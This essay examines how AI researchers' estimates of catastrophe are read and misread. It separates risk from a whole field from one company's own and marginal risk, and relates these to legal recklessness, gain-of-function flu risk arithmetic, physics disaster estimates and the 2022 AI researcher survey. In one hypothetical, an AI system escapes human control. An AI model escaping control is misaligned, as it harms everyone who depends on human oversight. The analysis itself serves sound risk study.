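# Risk from a field and risk from one's own work: how AI researchers' estimates of catastrophe are read and misread

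## What a stated risk of catastrophe can refer to

Many of the people who build and study artificial intelligence believe it could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. A good number of them express the probability as a percentage, and this personal estimate is informally called p(doom). The term began as shorthand in online discussion among programmers and AI researchers, and became widely known in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. Published estimates vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists, among others, the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99 percent and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

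A percentage alone doesn't specify whose work the danger would come from. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, took this as an admission that the company was building a weapon of mass destruction. Hubinger's estimate covered AI from every source, while Newport's title names only Anthropic. Whether it is fair to move from a risk posed by all AI to a claim about one company depends on quantities that people in these disputes seldom state.

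### A probability without a track record

p(doom) is a subjective probability, meaning one person's degree of confidence. It cannot be a frequency of the kind that insurers use, because there are no past extinctions by AI to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out the classic way to measure such confidence, which uses betting prices. A person believes in an event to degree p if she would be equally willing to buy or sell, at price p, a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. For example, someone who gives rain tomorrow a 10 percent chance thinks ten cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains.

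Someone who bets that the world will end could never spend the winnings. A man in Britain placed such a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999, and it would have paid him a million pounds. Philosophers avoid this problem by asking only what price a person regards as fair for a bet, whether or not she ever makes it. The lack of a track record is a harder problem. We can check a weather forecaster by collecting all the days for which she said 10 percent and seeing whether it rained on about a tenth of them. We can't check an estimate of extinction this way, because extinction happens at most once and would leave nobody to do the checking. A listener may still adopt an expert's number as her own, as most people do with the weather, but with p(doom) she would first have to choose between experts who disagree as widely as Yampolskiy and LeCun.

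Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that those who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling", as Axios reported. The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific but has no data behind it. She is right that the data are missing and that the decimal form makes the number seem more authoritative than it is. But a listener can still learn from the number what the speaker believes, which is largely what a charge of recklessness depends on.

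Even probabilities that express gut feelings have to be consistent with one another. If a person's probabilities break the rules of probability, someone can trade her a set of bets on which she is certain to lose money. A speaker who puts catastrophe at 10 percent is therefore committed to a 90 percent probability that it won't happen, and to whatever else follows by arithmetic.

Before calculating anything from a stated risk, readers need to know which outcome the speaker means and by when. Some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The deadline can also change when someone else repeats the estimate. Hubinger spoke of the next decade, but Shendruk restated his figure as a chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030.

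### Whose work the danger comes through

Suppose four AI companies, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Elm, do all the world's advanced AI work. They are equal in size, skill and care. A researcher at Alder says there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within ten years.

Her figure is a field risk: the probability that the work of everyone in a field, taken together, leads to catastrophe. With D standing for the catastrophe, the field risk is simply

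P(D)

which in her opinion is 10 percent. Own-work risk is the probability that catastrophe comes about through the work of one named person, team or company. For a company X it is

P(D and it came through X's work)

If any catastrophe would start with exactly one company's system, each of the four companies has an own-work risk of 2.5 percent, and these risks add up to the field risk. In practice, one can only say "about 2.5 percent", because a catastrophe could come through the work of more than one company. For example, Birch's system might escape human control through a technique that Alder had published. Where that can happen, the own-work risks add up to more than the field risk.

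A critic who reads the researcher's 10 percent as the risk from Alder alone overstates Alder's risk fourfold. Correcting that error still leaves the company with a one-in-forty chance of bringing about the end of humanity, which few people would find reassuring.

The marginal effect is the difference between the probability of catastrophe if someone does the work and the probability if they do not:

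P(D if X works) − P(D if X does not)

A positive result means that X's work adds to the danger, and a negative result means that it reduces the danger. The "if" is causal, so the reader has to imagine Alder closing its laboratories while everything up to that moment stays the same. Learning that Alder had closed would be different, because the news might be evidence of a government crackdown on the whole industry, which would change the odds for reasons unrelated to Alder's contribution.

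The effect of closing Alder depends on its rivals. If they carry on as before, Alder's 2.5 points disappear and the total falls to 7.5 percent. More plausibly, they hire Alder's researchers and sign up its customers. Each remaining company's own-work risk might then rise from 2.5 to nearly 3.3 percent, for a total of 9.8 percent. The total could even rise above 10 percent if each of the four companies publishes safety research that the others rely on. Without Alder's share of that research, the remaining three might reach 3.5 percent each, or 10.5 percent together.

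| Who withdraws, and what follows | Field risk afterwards | Risk that the withdrawal removes |
|---|---|---|
| Alder; rivals carry on as before | 7.5% | 2.5 points |
| Alder; rivals fill the gap | 9.8% | 0.2 points |
| Alder; rivals fill the gap without its safety research | 10.5% | −0.5 points |
| All four; no newcomer starts | 0% | 10 points |

So long as each catastrophe has a single source, own-work risk and marginal effect stand in a simple relation:

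marginal effect = own-work risk − the rise in everyone else's risk when X leaves

For Alder, the formula gives a marginal effect of 2.5 − 2.3 = 0.2 points if rivals merely fill the gap, and 2.5 − 3.0 = −0.5 points if they fill it without Alder's research. The marginal effect equals the own-work risk only when nobody else reacts. Alder's own-work risk follows from what Alder does, but estimating its marginal effect also requires predicting how Birch, Cedar and Elm would behave without Alder. That prediction can be self-serving, because Alder's directors have a strong incentive to predict that the rivals would behave badly.

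The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret. If all four companies stop and nobody replaces them, the risk may fall to zero. Yet their separate marginal effects add up to only 0.8 points on the milder assumption, and to minus 2 on the other. The totals don't match because each marginal effect assumes that the other three companies carry on, which is no longer true when all four stop. If they left one after another, the risk might go from 10 to 9.8, then to 9.2, then to 7, and finally to zero. The first company to leave would remove 0.2 points of risk and the last would remove 7, even though the companies were identical.

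This distinction is sound, but it can be used as an excuse. Each of four directors can truthfully say that her company's withdrawal would hardly matter, while the world still faces a 10 percent risk. A small marginal effect is a reason to doubt the value of stopping alone, but not a reason to refuse an agreement under which everyone stops. A director who cites her small marginal effect while working against such an agreement is helping to keep that effect small.

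The same reasoning applies inside a company. If Alder has a thousand employees, dividing its 2.5 percent evenly gives each an own-work risk of 0.0025 percent, or 1 in 40,000. An even division is cruder here than it was between the companies, because the head of model training and a payroll clerk don't contribute equally. The marginal effect of one person's job will often be smaller still, since Alder can hire a replacement, and someone who works on safety may reduce the risk. But even a small share of this risk can be a large expected harm. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 in 40,000 chance of extinction comes to 200,000 expected deaths.

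### Estimates that assume something first

Knowing whose work a risk estimate covers does not establish whether the estimate is conditional on an assumption, and vice versa.

A conditional estimate gives the probability of an outcome if a certain condition is met. For example, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects humans to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it "without more robust alignment". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Readers can't work out from this statement how likely Christiano thinks the loss of control is, because he did not say there how likely he thinks humans are to build superintelligence that way.

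An unconditional estimate already allows for the chance that nobody builds the dangerous technology, or that nobody builds it in time to matter. Let A be the event that someone builds superintelligence within ten years. Then

P(D) = P(A) × P(D|A) + P(not A) × P(D|not A)

where P(D|A) is the probability of catastrophe given that A happens. Suppose that the researcher at Alder gives A a 50 percent chance, and puts catastrophe at 19 percent if A happens and at 1 percent if it doesn't. Her unconditional estimate is 0.5 × 19 + 0.5 × 1 = 10 percent. She can honestly say "10 percent" to one journalist and "19 percent" to another in the same afternoon, and if both leave out the condition she will look as though she had changed her mind.

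Agreement can be just as misleading. A colleague at Birch puts the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 20 percent, and the chance of catastrophe at 46 percent if it arrives and 1 percent if it doesn't. The resulting p(doom) is again 10 percent (0.2 × 46 + 0.8 × 1), although the two disagree about nearly everything that goes into it.

None of this depends on whose work is at issue. Alder's own-work risk is 2.5 percent unconditionally, and 4.75 percent assuming superintelligence arrives within the decade, if the four companies remain equal in that case too. Alder's marginal effect can come from changing either the chance that superintelligence arrives or the danger if it does. If Alder's withdrawal slows the field slightly, so that the chance of superintelligence falls from 50 to 49 percent, the total risk becomes 0.49 × 19 + 0.51 × 1, or about 9.8 percent. If the pace stays the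 same but the loss of Alder's safety research raises the danger from superintelligence from 19 to 20 percent, the total becomes 10.5 percent. P(D|A) alone doesn't include the effect of Alder's work on speed.

For a company that is trying to build superintelligence, the conditional figure arguably matters more. The unconditional 10 percent is lower partly because nobody builds it in half of the imagined futures, and a company can hardly treat the failure of its own plans as a safety measure.

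### What recklessness requires

Critics who hear a high p(doom) often call the speaker reckless. The legal meaning of the word is defined in the *Model Penal Code* (1985), a model statute that the American Law Institute adopted in 1962 and that influenced new criminal codes in thirty-four US states. Under section 2.02(2)(c), a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that the harm "will result from his conduct". Disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. The definition covers corporations as well as individuals. The charge against AI researchers is usually moral, not criminal, but the legal definition is useful because it separates three requirements that everyday usage blurs: awareness, a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and a risk that results from the person's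 own conduct.

According to a criminal law textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, the awareness requirement is subjective and depends on what the person actually believes, while justification is objective and depends on what a reasonable person would do. A published p(doom) is very strong evidence that the speaker is aware of the field risk, but the accuser still has to show that she sees some of the danger coming through her own work. This is easy to show at Alder, because a researcher who believes the 10 percent estimate and knows that her company is a quarter of the field cannot plausibly put its share of the risk at zero. Her candour therefore exposes her to a more serious charge than a colleague who does identical work but sincerely thinks there is no danger. He cannot be reckless and is at worst negligent, which under the Code means that he should have been aware of the risk.

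Whether the risk is substantial depends mainly on own-work risk. The Code sets no threshold. It refers to the "nature and degree" of the risk, so the size of the harm can count as well as its probability. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which covers a state law that follows the Code, concedes that a precise line is impossible. A 1 in 40 chance of catastrophe would surely count as substantial wherever the line was drawn. Whether the single employee's 1 in 40,000 would count is less obvious.

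Whether a risk is "unjustifiable" depends partly on the marginal effect of the work that creates it. The Hawaii commentary quotes the reporter who drafted the Code as saying that "even substantial risks may be created without recklessness" by someone who serves a proper purpose, such as a surgeon. A surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation on a dying patient may have a high own-work risk, because the operation may well kill him, but a negative marginal effect, because he would be more likely to die without it. AI companies that say they make a dangerous race safer are offering a similar defence, which is respectable if the facts support it. But they lack the consent a surgeon normally has, because nobody has asked the eight billion people whom an AI catastrophe would strike.

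Section 3.02 of the Code, which Open Casebook's *Appendix* reprints, allows a person to do harm that he believes necessary to avoid a greater one. He loses this defence against a charge of recklessness if he recklessly brought about the situation that forced the choice. If he brought it about negligently, he loses the defence only for offences that require no more than negligence. By analogy, a company accused of recklessness can cite the race between AI developers in its defence only if it did not recklessly help start that race.

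The remaining requirement is that the risk result from the person's own conduct, which cannot be assessed without own-work risk. Section 2.03 of the Code requires, at a minimum, that the result would not have occurred but for the conduct. Marginal effect is the closest equivalent that can be applied in advance, to a probability instead of an event. New York's standard jury instruction on reckless homicide, available in Law of Self Defense's *NY CJI2d 125.15 Manslaughter in the Second Degree (Reckless Homicide)*, is somewhat broader, requiring only that conduct "creates or contributes to" the risk. That wording suits a field of several companies better because it makes it harder for each company to blame the others.

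Belonging to the same field as a dangerous actor does not make someone an accomplice under either wording. Section 2.06 of the Code requires an accomplice to have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence, and Alder's researchers have no such purpose towards whatever Birch may do. Within one company, however, a person who deliberately helps with the conduct that causes the harm, and who is herself reckless about that harm, can share in the offence. The section does not reduce her liability because she is one of a thousand. The American Law Institute's rule depends on what a person purposely helps to do, so dividing 2.5 percent by the number of staff settles less about each person's responsibility than it seems to.

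The next eight cases, starting with research on dangerous viruses, test accusations of recklessness against these requirements. In each, it matters which quantity the speaker stated, which one the accuser heard, and whether there was separate evidence about the speaker's own conduct. A field risk alone satisfies none of the legal requirements, but it can count against someone who controls much of the field, who could bring the others to a halt but declines to try, or who sped up his rivals and then cited their speed as his reason for continuing. A less dramatic possibility, also discussed below, is that someone believes the field risk is high and works at the centre of the field, but has never seriously asked what difference that work makes.

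## Dangerous virus research: risk per laboratory and risk from the whole field

Laboratories that handle dangerous germs keep records of infections among their staff, so scientists can estimate the risk from one laboratory before estimating the risk from the whole field. In 2014 and 2015, scientists disagreed about how likely a single laboratory was to start a flu pandemic in a given year. Their estimates differed by a factor of about 40 million, but both sides published their calculations, so readers can trace the difference to particular assumptions.

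### Bird flu in ferrets

In the early 2000s the H5N1 bird flu virus killed more than 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it seldom spread between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison each submitted a paper on altered viruses that spread between ferrets, the usual animal model for human flu. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, both groups sought genetic markers that health officials could watch for in wild viruses. Scientists call such experiments "gain-of-function" research because the virus gains a new ability.

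A US government advisory board asked the two groups to hold back publication, fearing that the details would help someone build a biological weapon. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop the experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Critics also worried about accidents, since a laboratory worker might catch an altered virus and carry it home. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for such experiments on flu, SARS and MERS viruses. It lifted the pause in December 2017 under new oversight rules, which *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes.

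The worst flu pandemic that anyone in this dispute considered would not cause human extinction, so it would not be a "catastrophe" in the sense used for AI. But the arithmetic relating the risk per laboratory to the risk from the whole field is the same.

### One laboratory for one year

Two months into the funding pause, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) published what they called an illustrative calculation in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. Marc Lipsitch was an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby worked at a health security centre in Baltimore. Both supported the pause.

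The estimate starts with infections in US laboratories that handle the most strictly regulated germs. Four workers at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, caught an infection at work over about 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year is one laboratory-year). That is a rate of about 0.2 percent per laboratory-year.

Most such infections go no further. For a flu virus that spreads easily between people, simple models put the chance that one infected worker sets off a global outbreak at between 5 and 60 percent. Multiplying the two figures gives

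0.2% × 5% = 0.01%  and  0.2% × 60% ≈ 0.1%

or one pandemic in every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years. A second set of records, from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work. That is about 1 percent per full-time worker per year, which leads to a higher pandemic risk of 0.05 to 0.6 percent per worker-year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38 percent of seven billion people and kill between 1 and 60 percent of those infected, which gives roughly 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The article as first printed has 2 million and 1.4 billion, which do not match these inputs. Multiplying the corrected totals by the chance of a pandemic gives between 1,700 and 1.6 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

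Lipsitch and Inglesby gave reasons why their figures might be too high or too low. Flu laboratories often have better containment than the average laboratory in the records, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people, so the risk could be lower. But the count of four infections leaves out those in laboratories at other safety levels, although the 2,044 laboratory-years include those laboratories, and countries with laxer standards might have more accidents.

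### Why Fouchier's figure is 40 million times lower

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier replied in January 2015 that an average over all laboratories was a poor guide to the risk from his own. He started from the same US records and lowered the estimate step by step to account for the safeguards in Rotterdam. He concluded that a worker there would catch the virus less than once in a million years, and that an infection would spread beyond the laboratory "far less frequently than once every 33 billion years". Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) disputed nearly every step in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*.

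| Fouchier's step | Lowers the risk by a factor of | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only viral infections, and counts per worker | 14 | A short record with no cases cannot establish a low rate |
| Airtight cabinets, training, work in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | Many workers in the accident records had such protection already |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | Same objection |
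| Infected staff shed less virus | 100 | Closer to 5 to 8, if the drugs come in time |
| Quarantine | 100 | Arbitrary, and useless if nobody notices the infection |
| A ferret virus spreads less well in people | 2 | Contradicts the reason for using ferrets |

The steps multiply to a factor of about 40 million, which is the gap between Fouchier's upper figure and Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Three of them (the factor of 10 and both factors of 100) multiply to 100,000. Without those three, the two figures would differ by a factor of about 400. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody knew how much safer his cabinets and procedures made the work, and wrote that he assumed a factor of at least 10. He based his factor for quarantine on the number of people a worker would meet. An adult normally meets about a hundred people in five days, while a quarantined worker would expose at most a partner.

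The first row of the table combines two changes. None of the four recorded infections involved a virus, so Fouchier replaced four cases with "less than one". He also counted by worker, which lowers the estimate for a laboratory with ten staff because the average laboratory in the records had 34. But the absence of viral infections does not rule out a rate close to the 0.2 percent he was trying to replace. When an event has not been observed, a standard upper bound on its rate is three divided by the number of observations, which for 2,044 laboratory-years is 0.15 percent.

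Multiplying the factors is also valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Antiviral drugs and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure, so if it is missed, both fail. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, quarantine can reduce the risk of spread at most tenfold, however strict it is. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed to three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014, in which staff moved dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories because they mistakenly thought it was harmless. Vaccinating the laboratory's workers does not protect people who receive such a sample elsewhere.

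Fouchier was right that a well-run laboratory's precautions should lower the estimate of its risk, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed to some extent. Their figure of 0.1 percent is the top of a rough range for an average laboratory, and nobody has measured the risk in Rotterdam. But Fouchier's estimate of 33 billion years holds only if several optimistic guesses are all right.

### How small risks add up

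Suppose that each laboratory-year carries the same risk p of starting a pandemic, independently of the others. The chance of at least one pandemic from n laboratories over y years is

1 − (1 − p)^(n × y)

If each laboratory runs a 0.1 percent risk per year, ten laboratories over ten years run a combined risk of 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent. The field risk (the risk from everyone's work together) can therefore be close to 10 percent even though no laboratory's risk exceeds 0.1 percent in any year.

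| Estimate used | One laboratory, one year | Ten laboratories, ten years | Thirty laboratories, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, upper | 0.1% | 9.5% | 26% |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, lower | 0.01% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Fouchier, upper | 1 in 33 billion | 1 in 330 million | 1 in 110 million |

On the upper estimate, each laboratory's own-work risk, the risk that comes through its work alone, is just under 1 percent over the decade. The risks of the ten laboratories add up to slightly more than the field's 9.5 percent, because the sum counts a decade twice if two laboratories each start a pandemic in it. Someone who mistook the field's 9.5 percent for one laboratory's annual risk would overestimate that risk by a factor of 95.

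Readers can also easily confuse infections with pandemics. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, calculated that ten laboratories would have a nearly 20 percent chance of at least one infection in a decade. By the estimates they cite, most such infections would probably not spread widely.

### Whether a small share is an excuse

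A laboratory director could truthfully say that her laboratory adds only a tenth of a percentage point a year to the risk of a pandemic, but if a pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, that is tens of thousands of expected deaths a year. Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, made this point in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* (2015), using Fouchier's own infection rate of one per million laboratory-years. At that rate, thirty such laboratories have a 0.03 percent chance of at least one infection over ten years. Klotz assumed that an infection would have a 10 percent chance of causing a pandemic, and that a pandemic would kill 140 million people. That makes 4,200 expected deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year. He wrote that no review board for research on human subjects would approve a project with that level of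 risk.

Klotz accepted only part of Fouchier's estimate, however, and left out his chance of onward spread. Including it reduces the expected deaths from 14 a year to about 0.004, or one every 240 years. The moral dispute therefore depends on the factors of 100 in the table. If they are sound, the risk is not substantial in any ordinary sense. But if they are badly wrong, dividing the field's risk among many laboratories doesn't make each laboratory's share acceptable.

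Under the Model Penal Code, a reckless person is aware of the risk he disregards, so it also matters that Fouchier sincerely thought the risk negligible and published a calculation showing why. His critics have a better case for saying that he should have known more. Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that he had earlier called his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", which is hard to reconcile with his later doubt that it would spread well among people.

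Whether a risk is justified also depends on what the work achieves. Flu pandemics have arisen naturally about every thirty years over the past century, as Fouchier pointed out, so research that helped prevent one could save more people than laboratory accidents would kill. Lipsitch and Galvani answered that under the Nuremberg Code, the postwar standard for experiments on people, the benefits must be unobtainable by other means. They argued that the same money would do more good spent on safer studies or on vaccines against many flu strains.

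Doubt about whether ferret results apply to people weakens Fouchier's side of this argument. If altered viruses often behave differently in people, creating them is somewhat less dangerous, but mutations found in ferrets are also less useful for predicting human pandemics. The 2009 pandemic strain spread around the world without a mutation that surveillance experts regarded as a warning sign.

Closing one flu laboratory would remove nearly all of its accident risk, since the closure wouldn't make accidents at other laboratories more likely. It might also reduce risk elsewhere. Lipsitch and Inglesby feared that the prestige of the work would attract less experienced laboratories, and that published methods would let others recreate the viruses. If they were right, the laboratory's marginal effect, the difference it makes to the total risk, would exceed the risk from its own work.

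### Physicists judging their own experiments

In two well-known cases from physics, people estimated the probability that work they or their colleagues planned to do would cause a disaster. At a 1942 meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the air. The bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and if the energy released heated the surrounding air enough, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, did the calculation and found this "incredibly unlikely". He recalled this in a 1991 interview that appears in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

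In 1946, a year after the first bomb test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in a report. They found that hot air, at any temperature, loses energy to radiation faster than fusion can replace it. They exaggerated the danger wherever the physics was uncertain, but still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and experiments had not yet tested parts of it.

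A different figure reached the public in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had directed the wartime laboratory in Chicago. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage, in which Buck reports that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had exceeded about three in a million, and that calculation put the chance at "slightly less". Three in a million was his limit for going ahead, but later writers repeated it as an estimate of the risk. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, who had not seen Bethe's calculations, and that ignition was impossible.

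If Compton did accept such a risk, it was easy to attribute, because a single project was about to set off a single bomb. The risk from the field, the risk from the project's own work and the risk that cancelling the test would remove were practically the same number. With about 2.3 billion people then alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to some 7,000 expected deaths. Compton also rejected the excuse that a rival might build the bomb first. He told Buck it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

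Particle colliders raised a similar fear about one laboratory's decision. Critics worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might create "strange matter" that would turn the whole planet into strange matter too, or that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, might produce a black hole. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One analysis put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion for each year the Brookhaven collider ran. At an Oxford conference, Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist who worked on black holes, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

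### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

A figure like 10⁻⁴⁰ is far smaller than the chance that a careful physicist has made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* that every such figure is a conditional estimate, which assumes that the argument behind it is sound. The unconditional risk also includes the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster in that case.

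Suppose that a safety report gives a risk of one in a billion, that one such argument in a thousand is flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The true risk is about a thousand times the published one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. The assumed rate of flawed arguments is modest, since a study of medical journals estimated that between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones.

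The Brookhaven safety case relied too heavily on the earth's survival as evidence of safety. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the collider started running. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw turned out not to have hidden a danger, but nobody knew that when the collider started.

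Ord and colleagues assumed that society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and that only one in 10,000 safety arguments of similar quality is wrong. Even then, the risk would be tolerable only if the chance of disaster, given that the safety argument was wrong, was below 0.15 percent. They admitted that hardly anyone knows what value to put on that chance, which is the weakest part of their method. A flawed safety argument isn't itself evidence of danger, and Bethe would presumably have put the corresponding chance of igniting the atmosphere close to zero.

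The authors also praised the CERN analysis of black holes for giving several arguments for safety. Theory predicts that the black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and dense stars would long ago have captured similar charged ones from cosmic rays and been destroyed. If they lost their charge as well, the survival of those stars would still limit how fast a black hole could consume the earth. Such arguments help most when they don't share a weakness, but several of Fouchier's safeguards would all fail if nobody noticed an infection.

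Lipsitch and Inglesby cited Ord and colleagues against Fouchier for this reason. Suppose his safeguards have only a 1 percent chance of failing together, and the risk if they do is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure of 0.01 percent. The overall risk would then be one in a million per laboratory-year, more than 30,000 times what he calculated. With Klotz's figure of 140 million deaths, that would be 140 expected deaths a year from one laboratory. The same correction barely changes an estimate that is already 10 percent. In an example from Ord and colleagues, it raises the estimate to 10.001 percent.

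### Where AI differs

AI researchers have no record comparable to the four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. No AI system has yet caused anything like a pandemic, and nobody has established which smaller failures would show how close such a catastrophe is. Fouchier and his critics could argue over a factor of 10 for airtight cabinets because they started from the same infection records. Two AI researchers who put the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent and 50 percent often have no shared starting figure to adjust.

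The flu formula also treats accidents as independent, which may be badly wrong for AI. A researcher might estimate a 10 percent risk because she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that everyone's safety methods fail on sufficiently capable systems. The companies' risks would then depend on the same large uncertainty. Closing nine out of ten flu laboratories would cut a 9.5 percent risk over ten years to about 1 percent, but closing nine out of ten AI companies might leave most of the risk in place if the last one builds the same kind of system with the same methods.

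The effect of closing even one AI company is also harder to predict than the effect of closing a flu laboratory. As in the example of Alder, rivals may take the company's place or lose the benefit of its safety research. There is no accident record to calculate these effects from, so most of the percentages in the AI debate come from asking researchers what they believe.

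## The survey of AI researchers and the airplane comparison

According to a widely repeated claim, half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of AI causing human extinction. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a New York Times essay, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) compared this to boarding an airplane when half the engineers who built it tell you it has a 10 percent chance of crashing and killing everyone on board. They asked whether you would still get on.

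The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the Center for Humane Technology founders Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote that half of "over 700 top academics and researchers" had given AI such odds of wiping out or permanently disempowering humanity, and that technology companies were racing to put everyone "on that plane". They blamed the race between companies and did not call the researchers reckless. They wanted AI to spread no faster than society could safely absorb it, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it.

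Others have tied the result more closely to the respondents. The forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* says that half of machine learning researchers believe in "a 10+% chance of our work resulting in an existential catastrophe". "Our work" can mean the whole field's work or each respondent's own, and only the first reading has any support in the questionnaire. People have also argued online about whether ordinary researchers are to blame.

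### Where the "half" comes from

The figure comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group whose lead researcher is Katja Grace. Between June and August 2022, the group wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17 percent.

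To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each respondent a random selection of the questions. One group estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 percent. A second group estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome. Their median answer was 10 percent.

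A third question went to nearly everyone. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5 percent. About 48 percent of respondents gave it at least 10 percent, and 25 percent gave it zero. These estimates are conditional on such machines existing, unlike the answers to the other two questions.

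The essay's "half" best fits the question about control. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin counted 162 people who answered that question, 81 of whom gave 10 percent or more. "Over 700" is the number of people who answered any part of the survey.

Sundin, a writer for the website Warp News, also objected that 162 answers from 4,271 invitations made a response rate of 4 percent. That is a mistake, because most of the 738 respondents never saw this question, so they cannot have declined it. The small sample does make the result less precise. With a different random 162 respondents, the share answering 10 percent or more could easily have been from 42 to 58 percent. A more serious uncertainty is what the 83 percent who never replied to the survey would have said.

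### How far the comparison holds

The engineers in the airplane comparison have all worked on one aircraft and seen its test results, and some may know about a crack in the wing. The survey respondents had published at one of two general machine learning conferences, which doesn't mean they had built any particular product. On the first page of the questionnaire, AI Impacts warned them that many questions involved "substantial uncertainties" and asked for their "current best guesses".

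AI Impacts did not ask researchers about their own systems either. Both extinction questions cover future AI from every source, so the answers are estimates of risk from the whole field. A researcher could answer 10 percent while believing that her own work was harmless, or that it made AI safer. In the question closest to measuring a marginal effect, AI Impacts asked how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with half as much research effort. The median answer was 25 percent less. If losing half of all researchers would have reduced progress by only a quarter, losing any one of them would hardly have mattered, although the same would be true of each of the others.

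The comparison also turns an open-ended probability into the risk of one flight. An airplane with a 10 percent chance of crashing on each flight would probably crash within seven flights. The 2022 survey questions had no end date. Spread evenly over a century, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe comes to about 0.1 percent a year. That is still a terrible risk when it applies to everyone, but it is different from a 10 percent chance of dying on a single flight.

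Everyone on the crashed plane dies, whereas the survey's wording also includes a permanent loss of human power, which people might survive. Harari and colleagues mentioned that outcome in a parenthesis when they reported the survey, but their opening airplane comparison leaves it out.

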